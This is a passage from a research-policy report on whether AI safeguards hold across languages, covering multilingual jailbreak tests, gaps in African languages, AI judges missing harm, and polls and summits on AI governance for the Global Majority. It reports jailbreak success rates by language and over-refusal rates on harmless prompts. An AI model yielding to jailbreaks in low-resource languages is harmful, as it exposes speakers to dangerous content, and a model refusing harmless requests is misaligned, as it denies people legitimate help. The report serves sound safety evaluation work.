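3. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal.
4. People who knew the language judged the same answers, and their verdict counted whenever the two disagreed.

The full set had 699 prompts per language. Of these, 251 were jailbreaks, which try to make a model ignore its instructions. Another 148 concerned privacy, and there were 100 each on violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property violations.

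On average, people accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. The acceptance rate in each language was within about 10 to 15% of the rate in English. Even a gap of that size can mean many more unacceptable answers, which double if acceptable ones fall from 90% to 80%.

Scores also varied widely by category, which the averages don't show. Safeguards against jailbreaks were the weakest, especially outside English, and those for intellectual property were the strongest in most languages. Privacy safeguards scored lower in English than in other languages, about 8 points below the best language for one model and 14 for the other.

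| Language | What the testers found |
|---|---|
| French | About 1 point from English on average, but 8 to 10 points worse on jailbreaks |
| Japanese | Jailbreaks succeeded 64% of the time on one model, against 26% in English; 33% against 23% on the other |
| Korean | 98 jailbreaks succeeded only in Korean, 29 only in English |
| Swahili | The two models differed by up to 31 points; some answers repeated the prompt or missed its meaning |
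| Farsi | 21 of 496 answers were unacceptable although the English version was acceptable |
| Cantonese | No clear difference from English, but the models rarely answered fully in Cantonese |
| Malay, Mandarin, Telugu | Some answers gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions; Telugu also had more gibberish |

Japanese has a great deal of digital text and Swahili has much less, but both had poor jailbreak results with at least one model. The results for Farsi and Cantonese look better partly because the testers didn't try the jailbreak prompts in those languages.

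Some answers weren't in the language being tested. In one set of Japanese tests, 62% of the answers were in English. Such an answer might be safe for a Japanese user but unreadable, and it provides little evidence of how the model behaves when it writes Japanese.

The testers call their findings indicative. They used only two models and took results from a single run in each language. Most languages had few human judges, and one person assessed all the Farsi answers. Japan's team also notes that the human judges could see which model wrote each answer and the AI judge's verdict, which may have influenced them.

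### Larger gaps in African languages

The studies reviewed by Lemofouet and colleagues generally report bigger failures in low-resource languages. The review's best-known figure, now dated, is from 2023, when researchers got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time in low-resource languages, compared with less than 15% in high-resource ones. Lemofouet and colleagues summarise their 50 studies without combining them into an overall estimate of the gap. They included only studies published in English, and found few safety tests for African languages.

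In *LSR*, Faruna (2026) put 14 harmful requests to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in English and four West African languages. The model refused about 90% of them in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, a Nigerian language with about two million speakers. A single request shifts a language's refusal rate by about 7 points, so the ranking of the languages is uncertain.

The scoring is a bigger problem because Faruna's program looked for English phrases such as "I cannot", so it would count a clear refusal in Yoruba as a harmful answer. The English requests were also blunter than the African ones, which had culturally familiar settings. The study documents real harmful answers in all four languages, but it can't show how much of the drop comes from the language itself.

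Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, looked inside models instead of at their answers. They studied Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili in open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Inside a model, a prompt becomes a long list of numbers. Subtracting the average list for harmless English prompts from the average for harmful ones gives a direction that earlier research has linked to refusal. Oppong and colleagues did the same subtraction in each African language and measured how much of the English signal remained:

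Retained signal = (English direction · African-language direction) ÷ (English direction · English direction) × 100%

The dots stand for multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results. A score of 100% means harmful prompts in the African language move the model as far in the English refusal direction as harmful English prompts do. A negative score means they move it in the opposite direction.

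For Swahili in Llama, the figure was 27% (4.73 ÷ 17.32). In the other 11 combinations of language and model in the main results, it was below 10%, and in six of them it was negative for directly translated prompts. This large loss of signal doesn't mean that the models answered more than 90% of harmful requests. A model might refuse in Hausa through another internal mechanism, and a weak signal may still be enough to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

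*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reports that models' internal representations still separate harmful prompts from harmless ones in low-resource languages, though less clearly, but that the models often fail to refuse the harmful ones. If this is right, developers could make progress by linking this internal signal to refusals, which should be easier than training models to recognise harm again in each language.

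### Have newer models narrowed the gap?

The studies so far variously measured people's verdicts on answers, English phrases in answers, and signals inside small models. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, October 2026) offers a more direct comparison that covers ten African languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Twi. The AI model Grok 3 generated situations set in particular African countries, with two harmless and two harmful prompts for each. Native speakers checked the situations and labelled the prompts, about 2,000 per language. The English prompts described the same African situations, so differences in scores should mostly reflect language rather than setting.

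For a selection of models, an AI judge scored how safely they handled the prompts:

| Model | African languages | English | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 2.1 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 5.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 19.0 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 46.3 | 82.2 | 35.9 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 36.0 | 78.0 | 42.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 43.8 |

The two closed models, available only through their developers' services, score close to their English results in other languages. The small open models score far below theirs, and the gap doesn't seem to be much smaller in newer models. Qwen3.5 has almost the same gap as Llama 3.1, which came out in 2024. The judge was an OpenAI model and may have favoured OpenAI's Luna, but that wouldn't explain Gemini's small gap.

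Gemini's score also makes Faruna's result look dated or overstated. Both studies tested Yoruba, Igbo and Hausa, and Faruna found drops of 35 to 50 points in these languages with an older Gemini model. The model may have improved, or better scoring may have removed an apparent gap. To find out, someone would have to run the same test on both versions.

English isn't always the safest language. Zhang and colleagues tested closed models in ten languages, using 61 configurations of model and settings. Twenty-two configurations gave unsafe answers most often in English, including all 16 of Grok's. Across those 16, 22.0% of answers were unsafe in English and 12.3% in Bengali. GPT models followed the expected pattern and often did worst in Swahili or Javanese. The reason Grok differs is unknown, but it is unlikely to be misunderstanding, because a check found signs of incomprehension in only 2.2%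 of its answers.

So the gap has probably become small for some leading closed models in the languages that researchers have tested. That doesn't help everyone equally, because small open models are the practical choice for the many African data scientists who, as Chege points out, lack GPUs. Adapting a model to a new language can also weaken its safeguards even when the added text is harmless, according to research that Lemofouet and colleagues cite. A Ghanaian start-up could therefore improve a model's Twi without noticing that it had become less safe.

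Safeguards can be improved without large models. When Azime and colleagues trained a small model, Tiny Aya Earth, on their prompts and answers, it got better at telling safe prompts from unsafe ones in African languages. Its F1 score, which combines missed harm and false alarms in one number, rose from 75.5% to 86.8%. They also built a filter with 270 million parameters that performed competitively with models up to 30 times larger.

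### When the judge misses the harm

People can't read every answer in a test with thousands of prompts, so researchers increasingly use AI judges. The joint test shows how much this choice can affect the result. Its AI judge and the human judges disagreed more than 5% of the time in six languages:

| Language | Disagreement between AI and human judges |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
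| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Korean | 6.7% |

Some of these disagreements were only about whether an answer counted as a refusal. In Swahili, the AI judge recorded "no refusal" for an answer that began "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't"). Other disagreements were about harm. In Japanese, people found 81 of one model's 400 answers unacceptable, but the AI judge accepted 40 of those, about half. For the other model, it accepted 19 of the 30 answers that people found unacceptable, nearly two-thirds. Without human judges, the test would have missed these failures. The AI judge never rejected an answer that people had accepted.

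The judge's most common mistake was accepting answers that opened with a warning but then gave harmful information. Names may also have affected its decisions. When the request was for a ballad about a gunslinger with illegal ammunition, it objected to the Farsi version, whose hero had an Afghan name, but not to the English version, whose hero was called Caleb.

Newer AI judges seem better. Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's verdicts with those of two people on 300 answers and found 93 to 97% agreement on whether an answer was safe. But native speakers took part only for Chinese, Thai and Bengali. For the other languages, the human judges relied on Google Translate, so they could have missed hints that were lost in translation. The agreement is therefore weak evidence that GPT-5.2 reliably judges answers in Javanese or Swahili.

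Human judgment isn't a perfect standard either. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed with one another, and some changed their minds when they saw the same answer again. The Frontier Model Forum recommends checking AI judges separately in each language before relying on them. A check can take fairly little work. For *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), a native speaker reviewed a sample of the AI judge's decisions on Somali answers.

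### When safeguards block harmless speech

A model that refuses everything would do well on most of these tests but be useless. Researchers check for unnecessary refusals by using harmless questions that look dangerous. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) gives the example "how do I kill a Python process?", which is about stopping a computer program.

Whether AI models refuse harmless prompts more often in other languages than in English depends on the model and the questions. In *TukaBench* (2026), models often refused close to half of the harmless prompts, with no clear difference between English and six African languages, though prompts in the African languages got more incoherent or irrelevant answers. *HealMed* (2026) used medical questions and found very few refusals. GPT-4o declined 1.5% of them in Swahili (6 of 400), 2% in Zulu (8 of 400) and none in English. The newer GPT-5.4 declined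 0.06% across nine languages, and Gemini 3 Flash declined none. Medical questions usually contain fewer alarming words than prompts written to resemble harmful ones, which could explain much of the difference between the two studies.

Incoherent answers make both errors harder to measure. Azime and colleagues found that models often failed to help with harmful requests only because their answers were garbled or incomplete. Counting only harmful answers would make such a model look safe, even though it didn't detect the danger and would answer a harmless question about vaccines just as badly.

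Safety training in more languages may reduce needless refusals. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a version of Llama refused 25% of harmless prompts in Amharic and 20.8% in Bengali, but only 6.4% in English. After multilingual safety training, the rates fell to 0%, 1.1% and 5.8%. A model that answered everything would also score 0%, so such results are useful only alongside a test of harmful requests.

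The two errors also occur in the filters that platforms and developers use to screen messages. Azime and colleagues found that Llama Guard and WildGuard mostly missed harm in African languages, while other filters more often flagged harmless text. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), two of whom work for a company called Tuteliq, argue that both errors occur because filters respond to how a message looks rather than to what it does. "Don't tell your mum about our chats" could come from an adult grooming a child or from an older brother planning a surprise present, and the words alone don't show which.

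Sabadin and colleagues tested five open filtering systems in eleven languages on harmful messages and harmless ones that looked similar. In 51 of the 55 system-language combinations, the system was less accurate than a native speaker. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed close to guessing in Arabic and in Hindi written with Latin letters, so the gap between the best- and worst-served languages grew. These results support the claim that current filters rely too much on surface features, but nobody has yet built the test sets needed to check whether a filter designed around behaviour would do better.

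The consequences of failing to catch harmful posts can be very serious. An assessment that Facebook commissioned concluded that before 2018 the company hadn't done enough to stop people using its platform to incite violence in Myanmar. Amnesty International reported that Meta's moderation later failed to detect and deal properly with posts targeting Tigrayans during the war in northern Ethiopia. A stricter filter might have caught more of those posts, but if it couldn't distinguish incitement from ordinary Tigrinya, it would also have removed messages from the people it was supposed to protect.

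### Harms missing from translated tests

Even a perfect translation of an English safety test covers only the dangers its writers thought of. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a study in which an OpenAI model, answering in Hausa, presented toxic local products as safe for people. An American test would be unlikely to mention those products, so translating it into Hausa probably wouldn't have revealed the problem.

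The same answer can also be more dangerous in one country than in another. Frontier Model Forum says that advice about biological materials may pose little risk where the law restricts access to them but give an attacker real help where it doesn't. Conversely, one prompt in the joint test treated copying T. S. Eliot's "The Waste Land" as a copyright violation, but Canada's testers noted that the poem's copyright expired there in 2016.

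Some of the most worrying answers in the joint test passed because they broke no rule. When asked about denying girls an education, a model strongly condemned the idea in English, but in Farsi it said only that girls could benefit from education, which counted as acceptable. That mild answer matters more in Afghanistan, where millions speak the closely related Dari and the Taliban bar girls from secondary school.

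Oppong and colleagues' results suggest that adapting the wording of a test isn't enough. They rewrote translated prompts to sound natural and fit local culture, but the models represented the two versions almost identically, with a similarity of 0.95 to 0.996, where 1 means the representations point in the same direction. For those small models, language seems to have mattered far more than cultural details. But most of the rewritten prompts came from an English list of harms, so they couldn't reveal harms that list had left out.

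Azime and colleagues went further by consulting two experts on AI governance in Africa about which categories of harm to include, but Grok still wrote the situations that the native speakers rated. The speakers could reject an unrealistic situation, but they would not have seen a danger that Grok left out. To find such dangers, researchers have to ask speakers to devise tests themselves, as community red-teaming does.

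## Who speaks for the Global Majority

A developer that wants Hausa speakers to devise safety tests has to decide which ones to ask. AI governance has the same problem on a larger scale, because governments, campaigners and researchers all claim to know what the Global Majority wants. Some of these claims can be checked against opinion polls, though the best-known polls seem to contradict one another.

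### What the polls found

The largest survey is the World Risk Poll, which Gallup runs for Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity. The foundation's *The world is split on its trust in artificial intelligence* gives the 2021 results. The other figures below come from the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) and its follow-up *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026), and Gallup's *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026).

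| Survey | Sample | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Risk Poll, 2021 | 125,000 people, 121 countries | Whether AI will "mostly help or mostly harm" people in their country in the next 20 years | 39% help, 28% harm |
| Melbourne and KPMG, November 2024 to January 2025 | Over 48,000 people, 47 countries | Trust in AI systems | Three in five trust them in emerging economies, two in five in advanced ones |
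| Pew, early 2025 | 28,333 adults in 24 countries, plus a US panel | Whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited | Median of 34% more concerned, 16% more excited, 42% equally both |
| Pew, February to June 2026 | Over 50,000 people, 37 countries | The balance of concern and excitement | Median of 37% more concerned, 41% equally both |
| Gallup, published September 2026 | Adults in 37 countries | Feelings about AI | More positive than negative in 34 countries |

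Pew found more worry than enthusiasm and Gallup found the opposite, but both can be right. About four in ten people told Pew they were equally concerned and excited. A Nigerian who expects AI to help on the farm but also expects a cousin to lose a job to it could give that answer and still report positive feelings to Gallup. Some of Gallup's figures also leave out people who have never heard of AI. Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, reports that in 25 countries, a majority of adults who are aware of AI expect it to improve their daily lives.

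How people feel about AI in general is also a poor guide to what they expect it to do. In 2025, only 16% of South Koreans told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI. In the 2026 survey, roughly seven in ten or more expected AI to lead to job losses over the next two decades, according to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026).

The World Risk Poll and the Melbourne survey differ on trust in AI in poor countries. *People and countries with lower incomes most wary of potential harms*, which reports the poll's results, found the most distrust where incomes were low. Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* found more trust in emerging economies, where 82% of people also reported benefits from AI, compared with 65% in advanced ones. Timing explains some of the difference, because the World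 Risk Poll was taken in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and a third of its respondents chose neither help nor harm. The two surveys also reached different people.

### People who are not online

Gallup interviews people for the World Risk Poll by phone or in person, while the Melbourne team used online panels. An online panel can match a country's mix of ages and sexes and still leave out everyone without an internet connection.

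Suppose that 40% of a country's adults are online and that 60% of them trust AI, or 24% of all adults. The share of all adults who trust AI could then be anything from 24%, if nobody offline trusts it, to 84%, if everybody offline does. If 30% of offline adults trusted it, the national figure would be 42%, about the same as in advanced economies, and the gap that the Melbourne survey found would disappear.

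Some evidence suggests that online samples lean towards optimism. Pew, which interviewed people face to face in ten countries including India, Kenya and Nigeria, found that people who use the internet almost constantly were more likely than others to be mainly excited about AI, and that people with less education were generally more concerned. The polling firm Ipsos, which relies mainly on online panels, warns that its samples in countries such as Indonesia and South Africa are more urban, educated or affluent than the population.

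Differences in sampling could explain why survey findings on Southeast Asia conflict. Stanford HAI, which draws on Ipsos and other surveys, calls the region's countries consistently the most optimistic about AI. Roupakia, a Cambridge researcher, used the World Risk Poll and found below-average optimism there, with 36% of men and 30% of women expecting AI to mostly help people, against 42% and 35% worldwide. The surveys also differ in their questions and dates, so sampling may not be the whole explanation.

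Sampling bias can't explain all the optimism in poorer countries. Pew's 2026 survey also found concern especially widespread in high-income countries. Pew's Moira Fagan links the fear of job losses to how much people have heard about AI, which is more in richer countries. In 2025 only 14% of Indians and 12% of Kenyans had heard or read a lot about it, compared with about half of Americans. If Fagan is right, some of the calm in poorer countries may fade as AI becomes familiar.

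Brazil shows how risky it is to cite a single poll. About half of Brazilians told Pew in 2025 that they were more concerned than excited about AI. Yet in a Public First poll of 18,000 people in 15 countries, which GZERO Media (2026) reported in June, Brazil ranked in the top four for the net share of people who expect AI to make society better. A Brazilian minister could quote the Public First poll to argue for faster adoption, while a campaigner could quote the Pew poll to argue for regulation.

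### Two statements in Geneva

Governments and campaigners both set out their priorities for the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. Uruguay delivered the G77's *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026). A few days earlier, two civil society coalitions, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, had published a joint statement, which APC's *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026) summarises.

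| | Group of 77 and China | Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Main problem | Unequal capacity to build, use and govern AI | "Neocolonial structures" that take labour and resources from the South |
| Who has too much power | Those with the greatest technological capabilities, without naming them | A handful of American and Chinese corporations |
| Human rights | No mention, though it supports safeguards against bias and respect for international law | Central to the kind of development they want |
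| Data workers | No mention | Their labour is "dehumanising" |
| Main requests | Training, technology transfer, voluntary finance | An end to "AI extractivism", corporate accountability, publicly owned computing power |
| Who should decide | Member states, with respect for national sovereignty | People in the South, who should lead |

The governments were more cautious about money than the coalitions. They asked for "innovative voluntary financing options", whereas the coalitions wanted to apply "common but differentiated responsibilities", a climate-law principle that gives every country duties but richer countries heavier ones. In AI, that principle could put heavy duties on China, which is awkward for a bloc that speaks jointly with China.

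Members of the Group of 77 may care about human rights even though the group's statement didn't mention them. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, notes that Uruguay's own statement referred to international human rights law. Uruguay evidently left the subject out when it spoke for the group's more than 130 governments. A joint statement contains what all the members will accept, so it is weak evidence of what most of them want. Japan's statement didn't mention human rights either, so the omission isn't unique to developing countries.

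Some governments also belong to groups with other priorities. Kenya and Ghana are members of both the Group of 77 and the Freedom Online Coalition, an alliance of 41 countries that wants AI governance to be based on human rights law, according to Media Rights Agenda's *Freedom Online Coalition Welcomes UN Global Dialogue on AI*.

The public doesn't clearly side with either statement. In an Ipsos survey of 32 countries, an average of 49% of people thought AI's potential benefits outweighed its environmental costs, and 39% disagreed. The Social Science Research Council, which reports these figures, adds that disagreement was more common in English-speaking countries and Western Europe. The coalitions' environmental concern may therefore be more popular in the North than among people with internet access in the South. But a national average is a poor guide to harm that falls on a few people.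 If a data centre lowers the water table in one district, its residents have a legitimate complaint even if the rest of the country is happy with AI.

### Governments, campaigners and experts

An elected government has the most obvious right to speak for a country, and on AI it often has public confidence too. Pew found in 2025 that 89% of Indians and 74% of Indonesians trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44% of Americans. These answers probably reflect opinions of the government more than of its AI policy, since in many countries they varied with support for the ruling party. Some people may also hesitate to criticise the state to an interviewer at their door.

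A government that demands a say in international negotiations can still silence its critics at home. Uganda chaired the Group of 77 in 2024, the year the UN negotiated its Global Digital Compact. Ugandan police had used facial recognition cameras to find suspects after opposition protests in November 2020. Uganda can still be right about the need for cheaper computing power, which its hospitals and universities lack whoever governs. But its use of surveillance makes the government a poor judge of whether foreign surveillance technology is safe for Ugandans. An agreement that helps states acquire AI in the name of sovereignty should therefore give citizens some way to challenge how the state uses it.

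Civil society groups can raise subjects that their governments avoid. The Tech Global Institute, for example, asked the Dialogue to address AI-enabled surveillance and the conditions of data workers, according to CADE's *Civil society submission urges UN AI dialogue to prioritise Global Majority governance*. *Pathways to inclusion*, a policy brief in the repository of the ethics organisation Globethics, calls civil society "rooted in communities and accountable to the public interest". That is true of some groups, but the public can't vote campaigners out. The Association for Progressive Communications (APC, 2026) told governments in Geneva that it spoke for 73 member organisations and 44 associates in over 60 countries, which is a more exact claim and one that anyone can check.

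Many groups also depend on money from abroad, including the Cape Town safety hub and the new data workers' organisation. A foreign funder can favour groups that already share its concerns, even if it never tells them what to say. Governments also exploit this dependence. Amnesty International stopped its work in India in 2020 after the authorities froze its bank accounts over alleged breaches of foreign funding rules. It is therefore reasonable to ask who chose a foreign-funded group's priorities, but its funding is a poor reason to ignore its evidence. Governments need outside help as well. In April 2026 the G77 asked for travel support so that representatives of developing countries could attend the Dialogue.

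Experts who have moved abroad are harder to classify. A Kenyan computer scientist at an American university may count towards Africa's share of a panel, though the university pays their salary and American colleagues decide on their promotion. They may have better access to frontier models than researchers in Nairobi and more freedom to criticise Kenya's government, but less recent experience of dealing with Kenyan regulators or unreliable internet. Panels could publish each member's nationality, country of residence and employer, so readers could see how many African members work in Africa.

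### Is the category too broad?

Critics of the term "Global Majority" can point to countries whose interests conflict. Kenyan data workers would gain from higher prices for labelling, while Indian start-ups that buy labelled data would pay more. Congo profits from high mineral prices, which make hardware more expensive for the countries that import it. A state-backed fund in Abu Dhabi has invested in OpenAI, so the UAE may gain from the concentration of AI that the Geneva coalitions want to end.

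The usual reply is that these countries are in a similar position because foreign companies own most of the AI they use and foreign governments write most of the rules. If so, they should make similar requests on issues where that position matters, and the Group of 77's statement partly supports this. The group's members agree that they need infrastructure, finance and a part in rule-making. The statement leaves out labour, minerals and surveillance, where some members would have to restrain themselves or one another. By September, members were also openly disagreeing about how much to regulate.

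Climate negotiations show that a bloc can survive such conflicts. The Group of 77 includes both Saudi Arabia, an oil exporter, and the Maldives, which rising seas may flood. They can jointly ask rich countries for money, but the Maldives presses for deeper emissions cuts through a separate alliance of small island states. AI diplomacy could work the same way, with the large bloc negotiating over access and smaller ones over data work or minerals.

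Public opinion surveys provide less support for treating the Global Majority as a single group. *Global public opinion split on benefits of AI finds new Oxford study*, from the Oxford Internet Institute, used the 2019 World Risk Poll and found that Latin Americans and North Americans were among the most sceptical worldwide about AI's benefits. Attitudes to China also vary. In Pew's 2026 survey, a median of 43% across seven middle-income countries trusted China to regulate AI, compared with 35% for the United States and 34% for the EU.

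The state broadcaster CGTN reported this survey under the headline *China leads US and EU in trust to regulate AI* (2026). But 43% is less than half, and the places where China led included Bangladesh, Pakistan and Sri Lanka, which have close economic ties with it. Across the 25 countries in Pew's 2025 survey, many of them rich, the median was 27% for China and 53% for the EU. Much of the difference is probably because the two surveys covered different countries, although Fagan says views of China have also improved in many middle-income countries.

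### A better measure of priorities

The polls described here mostly measure feelings, trust and expectations. They don't cover what people want their government to demand in Geneva, or what they would give up to get it. For example, a Kenyan who trusts AI might still rather have a law against police cameras than a national data centre.

A better survey would interview a random sample of people, including those who are offline, in their own languages. Gallup is collecting data on AI in more than 140 countries through its 2026 World Poll and expects to find many "aware nonusers", people who have heard of AI but never used it. Their answers will be more useful if the interviewer describes something specific, such as a camera that recognises faces at a bus station, instead of asking about "AI". Microsoft is Gallup's partner on the project, so publishing the full questionnaire and raw data would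 help outsiders check whether the questions favour companies that sell AI.

The survey should also make people choose between priorities, for example by asking each person to divide a fixed sum among internet access, models in local languages, protection for data workers, checks on police surveillance and prevention of AI-designed weapons. Half the sample could first hear short arguments for each option, to show whether priorities change as people learn more. Interviewers could separately ask people whom they would trust to represent them.

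A national sample of 1,000 would include hardly any data workers or people living near data centres, so researchers would need extra interviews with those groups and should report their answers separately. They should also publish each country's results before averaging them. If Kenyans and Bolivians differed from each other as much as either differs from Germans, a single figure for what the Global Majority wants would be misleading.

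## What seats in summits, safety institutes and UN bodies have changed

A government could represent its people perfectly, attend every meeting on AI and still change nothing. Suppose Ghana wants developers to test their safeguards in Twi. It could get as far as any of four levels:

1. Attending, where Ghana sends a delegation or signs the final document.
2. Setting the agenda, where safety in African languages gets a session because Ghana and its allies asked for one.
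3. Shaping the text, where the final document calls for such tests.
4. Changing conduct, where a developer runs the tests and fixes or withholds a model that fails them, or a government makes it do so.

Countries that help to negotiate an agreement do not always join it. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay took part in negotiating the Council of Europe's convention on AI, the first binding international treaty on the subject. Yet Okolo and Raji found that neither these five nor any other Global Majority country was among its 16 signatories by July 2025.

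### The 118 missing countries

The best-known measure of exclusion comes from *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI. The body checked which countries had joined each of seven AI initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD's AI principles, a G7 ministers' statement and the Bletchley Declaration. Seven countries had joined all of them and 118 had joined none.

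The figure of seven was inevitable because only seven countries belong to the G7. The figure of 118 is more informative, and the New Delhi summit of February 2026 allows a rough update. The published AI Impact Summit (2026) declaration lists 87 countries as endorsers. The last column comes from matching these countries against the members of the seven older initiatives.

| UN regional group | In none of the seven, 2024 | Endorsed the New Delhi declaration | In none of the eight (estimate) |
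|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 0 of 29 | 25 | 0 |
| Eastern Europe | 1 of 23 | 16 | 1 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 25 of 33 | 10 | 19 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 44 of 54 | 24 | 30 |
| Africa | 48 of 54 | 12 | 40 |
| Total | 118 | 87 | 90 |

One summit therefore brought in about 28 of the missing countries, half of them from Asia and the Pacific. The UN's trade and development agency was still using the old figure in June 2026, according to AZERTAC, the Azerbaijani state news agency.

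The advisory body did not count regional agreements or the UN's own, such as UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which nearly every state has adopted. If it had counted the regional ones, Africa would look very different. Okolo and Raji report that 49 of the African Union's 55 members endorsed a declaration on AI at a summit in Kigali in April 2025. Many African governments evidently sign AI declarations when an African country hosts. But a count of signatures measures only the first level.

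### Four summits compared

Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) compared the summits' declarations in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection from the think tank Carnegie India. The table combines their figures with the published list from New Delhi.

| Summit | Endorsed by | References to "AI safety" | Main promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | 15 | Government testing of new models before release |
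| Seoul, 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | 14 | Safety commitments by 16 companies, a network of safety institutes |
| Paris, 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 6 | Attention to sustainability, human rights and inclusion |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | 0 | Commitments by 13 companies on usage data and languages |

Participation didn't grow steadily. The Seoul row covers the leaders' declaration, while ministers from a larger group, including Kenya and India, signed a separate statement. Counts for New Delhi also vary. Singh and colleagues put the number of countries at 92. About 600,000 people attended the New Delhi summit in person, and more than 100 countries sent delegations.

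India's influence is clearest at the second level. As host, it set up seven working groups, on human capital, inclusion, trusted AI, resilience, science, access to AI resources and social good. Earlier summits had given these subjects much less attention. India also got the United States, China, Russia and Britain to endorse the same text, although the United States and Britain had refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration.

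The declaration won agreement partly because it requires very little. It "takes note" of most of the projects it mentions, a phrase diplomats use to acknowledge something without committing to it. A separate charter on spreading access to AI is also voluntary, and only 25 countries and organisations endorsed it.

The companies' promises come closer to the fourth level. Thirteen developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the Indian firm Sarvam AI, agreed to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and to strengthen testing in under-represented languages and cultures. The testing promise is close to what Okolo, Segun and others had asked for, and is unlikely to have been a headline commitment at Bletchley. TIME points out that the commitments did not overtly mention earlier summits' efforts to coordinate government action on AI risks.

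It is hard to check whether the companies keep these promises. Tech Policy Press notes that the summits have no permanent secretariat and no system for tracking commitments from one host to the next. A simple test would be to see which of the 13 companies have published safety results broken down by language before Switzerland hosts the next summit in 2027.

India's AI Impact Summit brought more than $200 billion in investment announcements, and India set a target of 100,000 GPUs by the end of 2026. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the week as "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments". The Paris summit had also produced large announcements, including €109 billion for projects in France. Hosting a summit seems to benefit the host country, but a data centre in India does little for other countries such as Malawi.

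The Seoul summit had the strongest effect on companies, although the fewest leaders signed there. Sixteen companies promised to publish frontier safety frameworks, and METR later compared those of twelve developers. Anthropic and OpenAI already had such policies, so the summit didn't prompt all of them, but it probably sped up the others. The frameworks focused on catastrophic risk, which matched the concerns of the participating governments.

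### Did wider participation push frontier risk aside?

References to AI safety fell from 15 to none while the number of endorsers tripled, but this alone doesn't show that the new endorsers caused the drop. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* links the shift from safety to the spread of AI with what the Global South wanted. India did want to discuss AI's uses in farming, health and education.

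The United States had its own reasons to avoid the word "safety". It refused to sign the Paris statement, which mentioned AI safety six times, but signed the New Delhi text, which never mentioned it. Between the two summits, it removed the word from the name of its own AI safety institute. At New Delhi, the White House official Michael Kratsios said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." Britain, by contrast, objected that the Paris statement did too little about AI's effects on national security.

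Four summits are too few to separate the effect of wider participation from that of the change of government in Washington. Counting uses of the word "safety" also overstates the decline in attention to it. The New Delhi text has a passage on "secure and trusted AI", and the British and American institutes still test whether models can help with cyberattacks and biological weapons.

The UN is a better comparison, because its membership is wider than any summit's and the United States can't dictate the agenda. Its Global Dialogue on AI Governance drew more than 1,500 written submissions. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group that ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. This supports the idea that including more governments shifts attention towards development.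 But safety stayed on the agenda, with safe, secure and trustworthy AI as one of the Dialogue's four themes.

### How far civil society got

Non-governmental groups gained access at each stage but little power. Few attended the Bletchley summit. The Paris summit included them in a steering committee and working groups but restricted access to the main event. The New Delhi summit put their sessions on the official programme and was open to the public. The Global Network Initiative's *MAP-AI at the India AI Impact Summit, 2026* reports that the initiative and an Indian university centre paid for the travel of four dozen academic and civil society experts from the Global Majority.

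However, civil society groups were not allowed in on the day the prime minister spoke to heads of state and senior executives. Tech Policy Press calls this pattern a "participation paradox", in which groups are invited to speak on more panels but are kept out of the rooms where governments settle the agenda and the text. It credits civil society with helping to bring equity and inclusion into the discussion, which is influence at the second level. The groups did badly at the third level, since the New Delhi declaration doesn't mention human rights.

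The problem is partly practical, because each host invents its own procedure, often late, and no rule governs how organisers should use written contributions. A small organisation in Nairobi can't easily plan or raise money for a process whose next host may be uncertain. The United Arab Emirates has said it will hold the 2028 summit, but as of March 2026 nobody had confirmed this.

### Kenya, India and the testing network

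The international network of AI safety institutes has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Kenya is the only African member, and none is from Latin America or South Asia. In December 2025 the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

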